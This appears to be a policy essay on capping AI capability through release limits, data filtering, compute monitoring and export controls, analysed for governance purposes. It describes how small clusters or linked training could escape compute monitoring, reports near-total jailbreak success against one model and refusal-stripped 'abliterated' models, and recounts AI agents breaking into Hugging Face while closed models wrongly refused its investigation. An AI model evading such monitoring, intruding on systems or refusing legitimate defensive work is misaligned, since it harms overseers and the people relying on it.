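DeepSeek published its own release limit on December 3, 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns each new model one of three levels in each of the four areas, so a model that is unremarkable overall can still fall into the strictest level for cyberattacks.

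| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

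A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. For L2 models, the company favours safeguards that still work after release and considers publishing in stages, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidx. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

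DeepSeek assesses whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model through its website and API. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, explains that approval for one does not carry over to the other, so DeepSeek could offer a model on its own servers and never publish it. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas without its hosted service's filters.

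This is a sensible minimum for a cap, but like Meta's tests of an unprotected Muse Spark, it leaves out what outsiders could add. DeepSeek also considers whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the example that a model able to deceive people but not inclined to do so differs from one that is inclined. This distinction is fair for a hosted service but offers little reassurance for published weights, since anyone can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning.

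The policy requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Zhidx's article lists how to quantify the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, quotes DeepSeek as saying it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The formula above could give that judgement some structure, because the experts would have to write down their assumptions about training, scaffolding, error and time.

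DeepSeek also makes the decision itself. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams including management, product and operations, and invites outside experts when necessary. These people may have good reasons to favour a release. Still, the policy is a clear improvement on common practice. An October SemiAnalysis study of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, cited by Actualno, found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31 models). DeepSeek now promises to publish a summary of its test results with every general-purpose model.

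### DeepSeek's rule under a frozen frontier

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model's level can fall even though its ability stays the same. While the frontier advances, a model in L3 today can drop to L2 within months because closed models have overtaken it. When someone else publishes the weights of a better model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and the company can release it with no special conditions.

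A cap would stop part of this slide. For example, if the best permitted systems stayed at 160 on Epoch AI's index, the border between L2 and L3 would stay there too. (DeepSeek compares models by field, but a single number illustrates the problem.) A model at the cap would always need a documented safety margin.

Models just below the cap would not need a safety margin. Suppose the cap is 160 and the best open model scores 150. New models at 155 and 159 would both fall into L2, so DeepSeek would have to analyse the risks and get the committee's approval, but the safety margin becomes compulsory only at 160. Once somebody published the model at 159, every model below 159 would be L1. The rule would therefore require a margin only for models that had already reached the cap and had no margin left.

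The red-line analysis might still stop such a release. DeepSeek records both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, so a careful committee could object to a series of small increases. But the outcome would depend on the committee's judgement, whereas a release limit would decide the matter in advance.

A regulator could fix this fairly simply by starting L3 at the cap divided by the margin instead of at the frontier, while keeping the three levels, the separate risk areas and the tests without filters. The border would then stay fixed when a rival published a stronger model. The regulator would also need to add general ability, and preferably AI research, to the four risk areas.

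### Making weights hard to improve

The margin could be smaller if developers could publish weights that outsiders could not improve. Attempts so far have aimed only to keep a model from learning or revealing one kind of dangerous knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough of these experiments. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, which they used only for the final 50 billion tokens, a small language model reread the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1%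 of the training compute.

To measure the effect, they used multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

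The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Outsiders can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted the attack for about 10,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

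This attack was much longer than those tried in earlier studies, but it still cost only roughly \$70, based on about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips at \$2 per chip-hour. It used about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and an outsider could use nearly 800 times as much before reaching the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The outsider might run out of specialist text first, though, since the attack already went through its dataset twice.

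Data filtering and compute limits could support each other. If a filter removes 8.4% of the training data, restoring everything it removed takes about 8.4% of the original training compute. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, that is about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which nobody would have to report. For a model like Kimi K2.5, it would be $4.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost five times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. However, an attacker needs only the dangerous part of the removed text and so could use much less compute.

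The filtered models still did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, as they would if a scaffold let them search the web. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. In the formula, filtering lowers the gain from training but can raise the gain from scaffolding, because a model that lacks a fact benefits more from looking it up. OpenAI's filtering appears to have had only a small effect on gpt-oss's biology scores, which is consistent with these results.

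Other methods have worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing false documents about dangerous biology into the training data and found that this often increased the filtered models' scores. They chose not to use another method, TAR, because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities. The safeguards in current open models can be even weaker. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found that attackers with little skill could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every field they tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

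Actualno reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking ability, without explaining how they did it or how large the reduction is. If the companies used training after pretraining to make the models avoid hacking, the record of earlier safeguards suggests that others could reverse this quickly. If they filtered the pretraining data, the reduction would probably last longer, but hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it draws on ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix software flaws already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

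General ability is even harder to limit this way, because a model acquires it from nearly all of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter to leave unrelated abilities intact, and it did. That makes the filter useful for preventing misuse but almost useless for capping general ability. If a test of general ability covered 20 fields equally, a model that had lost one of them completely would score only 5% lower. It could still plan, write programs and learn from documents, and outsiders could use those abilities to make up for what it had lost.

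Filtering out enough training data to limit general ability would remove most of the code, maths and science that make a model worth publishing. A model that resisted all further training would also be of little use to the hospitals, companies and researchers who want open weights they can adapt. Filtering could still justify a smaller margin for one dangerous field, if testers had tested the filtered model with both fine-tuning and web search. If the training gain in biology fell from 5 to 2 and nothing else changed, the margin for biology would fall from 230 to about 90, while the margin for general ability would stay at 230.

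## Checking whether limits on computing power are enough

A 230-fold margin would keep most of today's useful open models unpublished. That is a lot to give up if governments could get the same protection by controlling chips. The argument for chip controls is that weights can circulate freely because nobody can raise a model past the cap without a lot of computing power, and governments can control who has it.

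### Why the MIRI draft draws the line at 16 chips

Article V of the MIRI draft requires every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Governments get 120 days to find and register these clusters. They must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Smaller sets of chips can stay where they are, without monitoring.

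Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone links them to work on the same job. Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, exceed the limit.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly to leave hobbyists alone, since 16 cost about \$500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. They also chose it because small clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The threshold is already well below 100, though they would consider lowering it to 8.

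Their other reason for drawing the line at 16 chips is that training on so few is slow. They estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP, the size at which reporting begins, and two years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit on new training runs. They consider two years impractical enough to deter people. But in explaining the 16-chip line, they don't give the time needed to reach the $10^{23}$ limit on post-training, which protects against people improving published weights.

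### How long the banned run takes

The missing figure is easy to work out. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's peak speed compared with 16-bit numbers, and achieve half of that peak. Sixteen chips then perform $1.58 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, so the time is

$$\frac{10^{23}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 73 \text{ days}.$$

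With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, the run would take 183 days. An outsider could therefore reach the banned size in ten weeks to six months, on chips that nobody has to declare. The run would still be illegal, because the draft forbids using undeclared chips for prohibited training, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice it. Two eight-chip servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building.

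For a $10^{23}$ FLOP run to take two years as well, unmonitored clusters could be no larger than 1.6 H100s. Inspectors would have to look for single workstations, so it is more realistic to assume that some groups will do post-training on this scale and to include it in the effort $E$ that testers allow for before release.

The 16-chip line is much better at preventing people from training a new model. At 40% of peak speed, a 16-chip cluster performs about $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a year, so it would take 29 years to train Kimi K2.5 from scratch. Anyone who downloads the published weights skips that training, which is the main weakness in the claim that chip controls make it safe to circulate weights freely.

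### R1 on sixteen chips

DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1. Its H800 chips calculate about as fast as H100s, so 16 H100s would take about 383 days. A team that already had good examples of reasoning could skip R1-Zero, which took 101,000 of those hours, and finish in about four months.

A small cluster might not have enough memory to do it in practice. Training all of a model's weights the usual way takes about 16 bytes per weight, to store the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. For V3's 671 billion weights, that is 10.7 terabytes, while sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1.28 terabytes in total.

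A team can get around this by keeping some of the data in ordinary computer memory, which makes the run slower. It can also freeze the published weights and train only a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Thinking Machines reported in 2025 that LoRA did as well as full training in its reinforcement learning experiments, though on much smaller models than V3. So a year is a reasonable guess for a skilled and patient group, but it has not been measured.

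### What a limit on speed misses

Memory also determines whether someone can run a very large model at all. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold. Nvidia's H200 is practically as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H200s have 2.26 terabytes, enough for the weights with about 0.86 terabytes left for the text the model is working on. Both clusters count as 16 H100-equivalents, and neither needs monitoring.

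Scher and colleagues concluded that memory matters less than speed. That is right for training a large model from scratch, where the number of operations determines how long the work takes. But when running a model, a cluster with too little memory can't easily run even one copy at a useful speed, while a cluster with enough memory has computing speed to spare. If nearly all of Kimi K3's weights are in its 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time, each token uses about 50 billion weights and takes about $10^{11}$ operations. At a tenth of their peak speed, 16 H200s could generate nearly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 copies at 50 tokens a second each, if the spare memory can hold all their working text.

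One copy of the model can run without AI chips. For each token, the computer must read about 25 gigabytes of active weights, so a server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, readable at 500 gigabytes a second, could generate up to 20 tokens a second. Its processors count as a small fraction of one H100. Smaller models can run on less powerful hardware. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device.

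A regulator could add a memory limit, for instance by also monitoring any cluster with more than a terabyte of the fast memory built into AI chips, which would include a cluster of eight H200s. But people could compress Kimi K3 to about 2 bits per weight, or 0.7 terabytes, with some loss of ability, and run it on five H200s. A memory limit would make the largest models harder to run for a while, but it would do nothing about a smaller model that is just as capable.

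### Joining small clusters over the internet

The 16-chip line would also be much less effective if outsiders could combine many small clusters into a large one. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each cluster trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the clusters average their changes. With eight clusters, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

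Prime Intellect used a version of this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The training ran on up to 14 servers across three continents, each with eight H100s. Each server was below the 16-chip line, but together they had up to 112 chips and performed about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. Volunteers trained it over the internet in a network that anyone could join without permission. Training its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly half of the MIRI draft's limit for a new model.

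Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest runs of this kind were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but were still about a thousand times smaller. The gap would close in five years if both trends continued, which seems unlikely because organisers would have to recruit an enormous number of chips. But a run can break a cap without matching the frontier. If slower connections did not reduce efficiency, five clusters of 16 H100s could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in a year, and about 85 such clusters could match the compute Cursor used for Composer 2. The hardware for those 85 clusters would be worth about \$42 million at 2025 prices.

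Reinforcement learning is especially easy to spread across different locations, because most of the chips only generate answers. They occasionally need a new copy of the weights, and they send back text. Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that this works over the internet with a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2.

The MIRI draft covers such projects, since it counts chips linked to work together as one cluster however slow the link, but they are hard to detect. If the clusters exchange one byte for each of 72 billion weights every few hundred steps, each exchange takes about ten minutes over a 1 Gbit/s connection. That connection has one twenty-fifth of the bandwidth in the draft's definition, and the traffic would look much like any large file transfer.

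Memory is again the main obstacle, because each site normally holds a full copy of the model. The largest model trained this way is far smaller than Kimi K3. Inspectors might also learn about an open network like Covenant's by joining it. A closed group of a few companies or universities would be harder to catch.

### What cloud providers and inspectors could see

Nearly every commercial data centre has more than 16 H100-equivalents, so under the MIRI draft, chips rented from one would almost always be monitored. This is the strongest part of the case for compute limits, because renting is the easiest way for outsiders to get computing power. Without it, they would have to buy the hardware and run it themselves.

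A provider can see who pays, how many chip-hours the customer uses, how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. Under the draft, the first step in monitoring is to determine whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Pretraining should be fairly easy to recognize, because thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern for weeks.

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because most of the computing goes into writing answers, just as in a chatbot service. It can also be passed off as ordinary use of an open model. Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, cites a Mozilla report in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* which found that open models now do about a third of the world's AI work, so a cloud customer running one would attract no attention. To be sure that nobody is training the model, an inspector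 would need to check whether its weights change. That means looking inside the customer's software, which a hospital or a bank would resist. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, and hope that security features built into chips will later make inspection less intrusive. They estimate that these features will take two to five years to develop.

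A customer could also split a project among several providers, each of which would see only a modest order. The technical body would need to combine the providers' records with a ledger of starting weights.

Countries outside the agreement would have no inspectors. MIRI argues in a post that members could keep chips from these countries, because American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Older chips would gradually wear out, and monitoring would prevent outsiders from using members' chips remotely. MIRI sees some risk that such a country could make up for its lack of chips with better methods, but expects that to take many years.

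That estimate is less reassuring if the weights of a model near the cap are public, because the country could start from that model instead of training its own, and could use it to help find better methods. MIRI also notes that a country with few chips couldn't run high-end models at a competitive cost. That would hurt a business selling AI services, but a government that wants a system above the cap may not care what each answer costs.

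### The argument that outsiders lack the compute

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposing case. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. In his view, the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI until nobody can contain the result. Today's open models aren't capable enough to start this process and can't work on their own for long enough. Even if they could, organisations outside the leading companies would not have the huge amount of compute that AI research takes. He therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and doesn't think this requires banning open weights.

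There are good reasons to think limits on computing power may be enough, because AI researchers have to test their ideas and the tests need chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more compute than outsiders. At that ratio, an experiment that takes a leading company one hour would take an outsider 14 months. An outsider with 16 H200s might have 300 copies of Kimi K3 proposing experiments, but the same chips would also have to run the experiments. Even a million small groups would not overcome this limit, because none of them could run a large experiment alone.

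The closed models' lead also matters because it gives defenders time. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the lead at about six months and predicts that it will last.

danielms also thinks that the gap is probably widening, and cites an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's estimate that about 80% of the speed-up comes from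 using AI in the research, a figure METR considers very uncertain.

This evidence gives danielms some support. If Anthropic kept its doubled pace and open developers stayed at the old one, a four-month lag would grow to ten months within a year. But METR assessed only Anthropic, so a widening gap is an inference. Raschka found a short lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, so the gap did not yet appear to be widening, though a comparison of released models leaves out the unreleased ones that METR saw.

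Anthropic already had a great deal of compute, and METR was explaining a change in pace, so the finding about training compute doesn't show that compute is unimportant. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who attribute Anthropic's progress to even faster growth in spending on compute. That spending also pays for experiments and for running AI assistants. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments in the next 12 months, although it isn't confident about this. None of this shows how quickly a group with 16 chips could make progress.

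On the other hand, the finding suggests that AI assistance can speed up research without training compute growing any faster than before. If the faster research produces methods that work with fewer chips, outsiders could use them once they became known. Anthropic appears to take that possibility seriously. It removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as explaining that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the details commercially sensitive, and he may have been thinking mainly of rivals with plenty of chips.

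METR's numbers have other weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest internal model, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People still lead the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

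danielms is probably right about today's priorities. The frontier companies are much closer to self-improving AI than anyone working with published weights, and a government that could do only one thing should restrain them first. But his argument is about what is urgent while those companies keep advancing. Once the best open models had caught up under a cap, outsiders would have models about as good at research as the permitted systems, though far fewer chips to run them on.

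Breaking a cap is also a much smaller task than starting runaway self-improvement. Someone who begins with a model 2 points below the cap needs to add 2 points only once, so the compute needed for a full AI research programme is a poor guide to how hard that is.

### Which threats the limits stop

A better guide is how long an unmonitored cluster would need for the kinds of project that outsiders and developers have already carried out. These times assume a cluster of 16 H100s with enough memory. They are based on reported chip-hours where available, and otherwise assume the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

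| Project | Compute | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's work on Composer 2 | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 85 years |
| Training Kimi K2.5 from scratch | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 29 years |
| Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, with experiments | 750,000 chip-hours | 5 years |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 1 year |
| Fine-tuning V3 on 800,000 answers | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | 3 days |
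| Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | 3 days |
| Searching for a merge of large models | $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | 15 hours |
| Making 2,300 attempts at one problem | $4.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP | 12 minutes to 2 hours |

If inspectors can find larger clusters and keep small ones from joining together, compute limits stop the three largest projects. They would also slow down a project like R1 considerably, and a team that has to wait a year for each result has time for few failed attempts. Without these effects, a release limit would need a far wider margin.

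The limits hardly affect the other four projects or scaffolding. Lowering the threshold from 16 chips to 8 would lengthen a three-day fine-tuning run to six days.

How much protection compute limits give depends on how capable the best weights already in circulation are. A government that controls large clusters can prevent nearly everyone from passing the cap if doing so takes a project the size of Cursor's. But if three days of fine-tuning and a good scaffold are enough, a government can reliably intervene only before somebody publishes the weights.

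## Restricting the publication of weights

Once a model's weights are published, a government has to deal with everyone who has a copy instead of one developer with one set of files. Restricting the publication of weights doesn't have to keep the public from using a model, because a developer can let people use it without giving them the weights.

### Five ways to release a model

| Form | What it protects | What it costs | Who has to cooperate |
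|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Outside research, competition and users' independence | Any chance to withdraw the model later | Nobody except the developer |
| Delayed release | Time to test the model and cancel its publication | Users wait, and some go to a faster rival | The developer and the testers |
| Weights for vetted users | Detailed research and private use by trusted groups | Every copy can leak, and small groups may miss out | The developer, the vetting body and every recipient |
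| Supervised service | The power to monitor, block and withdraw | Privacy, independence and some kinds of research | The developer, and customers who accept monitoring |
| No release | Both the weights and the model's answers | Outsiders can neither use the model nor check it | The developer and its staff |

Özcan and colleagues want the form of release to depend on how safe the developer can show a model to be. A release limit is a simple version of this. Developers could publish the weights of models below the limit, but would have to choose a more restricted form of release for models between the limit and the cap.

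Delaying the publication of weights does more to limit misuse than to enforce a cap. If a model is good at hacking, a few weeks give software companies time to repair the flaws it can find. But outsiders can improve the weights just as much after the delay as before it. If the cap has a fixed end date, a delay leaves less time for better methods to accumulate. With methods improving old weights by a factor of 1.5 a year, as in the earlier example, waiting a year reduces the necessary margin by a third. The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the publication of its weights would reduce it by about 1%. A delay helps enforce a cap mainly because someone can still cancel the release after seeing the test results.

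Giving the weights to vetted users works only while all of them keep the files secure. Suppose 50 organisations hold the weights, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing them to a thief or a careless employee. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.99^{250} \approx 92\%$. With five holders, it is 22%. (The 1% is an illustration, and real risks would vary a great deal between holders.)

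A developer can avoid this by vetting users and keeping the weights on its own servers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic did so with Mythos 5 in June, when the US government approved access for organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

The same episode shows how much control a supervised service preserves. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Because of the letter, which the government never published, customers who had built their work on Fable 5 lost access to the model for almost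 three weeks. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, France's President Macron warned at the G7 summit that such switch-offs would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, responded in July with a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the signatories as acknowledging "real and distinct risks". They argue that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

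Anthropic didn't sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a blog post that the company had never advocated a ban. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, whatever their origin or licence. He worries most about biology, where a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years to build. Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to protect itself from cheaper competitors. That may be a motive, but we can't judge from it whether the tests are a good idea.

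The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since neither wants a general ban. A writer in Tech Policy Press agrees with the companies that a ban would be a terrible idea, but denies that open models should therefore be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. However, a mandatory test achieves little unless failing it has consequences. If developers must keep the weights of failing models private, the rule restricts publication much as a release limit would. The two sides probably disagree about how many models should be restricted in this way.

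The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute accepts that few models may meet all these conditions.

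Under a cap, the range would probably disappear. American releases would have to keep up with improving Chinese models until they reached the release limit, and the schedule would then require a stronger model than the limit allowed. The antitrust protection could still help a cap, because competitors who agree to hold back a product otherwise risk a lawsuit for collusion.

Hedlin argues that the United States should lead in making open models safer, because Chinese models will otherwise spread with weaker safeguards. He wants the government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid when they deliver open models that meet set standards for performance and safety. A regulator could add to those standards a limit on the ability a model can reach. He also proposes that closed laboratories sell distillation rights to open ones. This is harder to reconcile with a cap, since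 distillation is one of the cheapest ways to bring a published model close to the best closed models.

Most of these arguments are about misuse, and only some apply to a cap. The argument that nobody can recall published weights applies fully. So does Amodei's objection to a US ban on using Chinese models, that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would also not stop a private group from downloading a model and improving it.

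The ease of removing safeguards matters much less. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, but removing it hardly makes a model more capable and so hardly brings it closer to a cap.

### What a restriction would cost

A release limit would concentrate power more under a cap than it would today. The public now gets models about as capable as the best closed ones three to eight months later. If the cap were 160 on Epoch AI's index and the release limit 150, the public would stay 10 points behind, or about a year of recent progress, for as long as the cap lasted. The 230-fold margin in the earlier example would leave the public much further behind.

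The cap would at least stop the leaders from moving further ahead, which nothing does now. A government could also require several companies to offer their best permitted models to everyone on equal terms. This would help with prices and access, but customers would still depend on a few suppliers and on the governments that regulate them. Customers abroad have good reason to worry about this dependence after the events of June. An essay in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build such models, and that many can't afford to depend on expensive closed ones.

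Restricting publication would also hinder outside research, because researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings or test how fine-tuning changes it. Much of the evidence on post-release gains comes from academics who downloaded a model. They could continue this work on older models and on new ones below the limit, but the findings might not apply to models at the cap, which alignment researchers most need to understand.

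Developers could let outside researchers work with the weights on secure machines that allow results to leave but not the weights. An independent body should choose the researchers, since a company might prefer not to admit its critics. This arrangement would be slower than downloading the weights, and it would exclude many people with good ideas but no reputation. A cap is meant to provide time for alignment research, so slowing that research and excluding people from it would reduce the cap's benefits.

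The best evidence that defenders need open models comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers.

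This is a strong argument against relying on closed services with automatic refusals, but a weaker one for publishing near-ceiling models, because the closed models were at least as capable as GLM-5.2 and failed only because they refused. Vetted defenders could get versions without those refusals, but they would need to arrange access before an attack, since a company with intruders in its network can't wait weeks for approval. Small companies might never think to apply. GLM-5.2 would remain available under a release limit for new models, but the stricter limits considered earlier would block its successors.

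Vetted defenders can match attackers if the cap holds, because attackers can't have anything more capable than the best permitted closed models. Defenders would fall behind if someone raised a published model's capabilities above the cap. Publishing the weights of models near the cap would help some defenders in the short run, but it would also make it more likely that someone exceeds the cap and defenders fall behind.

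### What US export law can reach

The United States has already had an export control on model weights, but it was never much use against publication. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains the rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, including later training. The rule had three important exceptions:

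- It did not cover published weights at all.
- It did not cover a closed model built from published weights if the extra training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher.
- It did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model.

The allowance of $10^{25}$ operations is 100 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. Under the third exception, each larger open release would also have exempted more closed models from control. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule formally removed the control on weights, effective November 19, 2026.

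The exception for published weights reflects the fact that export law controls transfers to particular people and places. Once a file is available to everyone, there is no particular transfer to license. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The government could enforce a cap by restricting developers before they publish weights. The June letter to Anthropic shows that the Commerce Department can demand a licence from a single company without first writing a public rule. The department relied on a law about emerging technologies and a regulation against military-intelligence uses in countries including China and Russia. It is uncertain whether those powers extend this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as an open question whether a company exports anything when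 its model answers a foreign user. Sending weights abroad looks more like an export than answering a question does, but posting them publicly also looks more like speech.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the American constitution's protection of speech covers weights, and recommends designing any licensing system as though it might. American courts have generally expected a licence for speech to come with clear criteria, a quick decision and a chance to appeal. A release limit with a published test could meet these conditions fairly well, but a secret letter based on an official's view of national security could not.

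None of this gives the United States much power over a laboratory that publishes from China. The 2025 rule covered some foreign models trained on chips subject to American export law, but it exempted those with published weights, and the November rule ended the coverage of foreign models as well.

Chips are the other point of control. BIS (2026) announced on November 15 that it was closing a gap that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a company based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An H100 has about 15,800 of these units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts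 serving such a customer.

This rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models abroad, which could slow the supply of weights near the capability ceiling. It does little to stop people from improving weights that are already public. A team with 760 H100s would stay under the rule's threshold and could, in about eight days, repeat the 147,000 chip-hours of training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1. The rule also targets companies by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, so an American or European group can rent as many chips as it likes.

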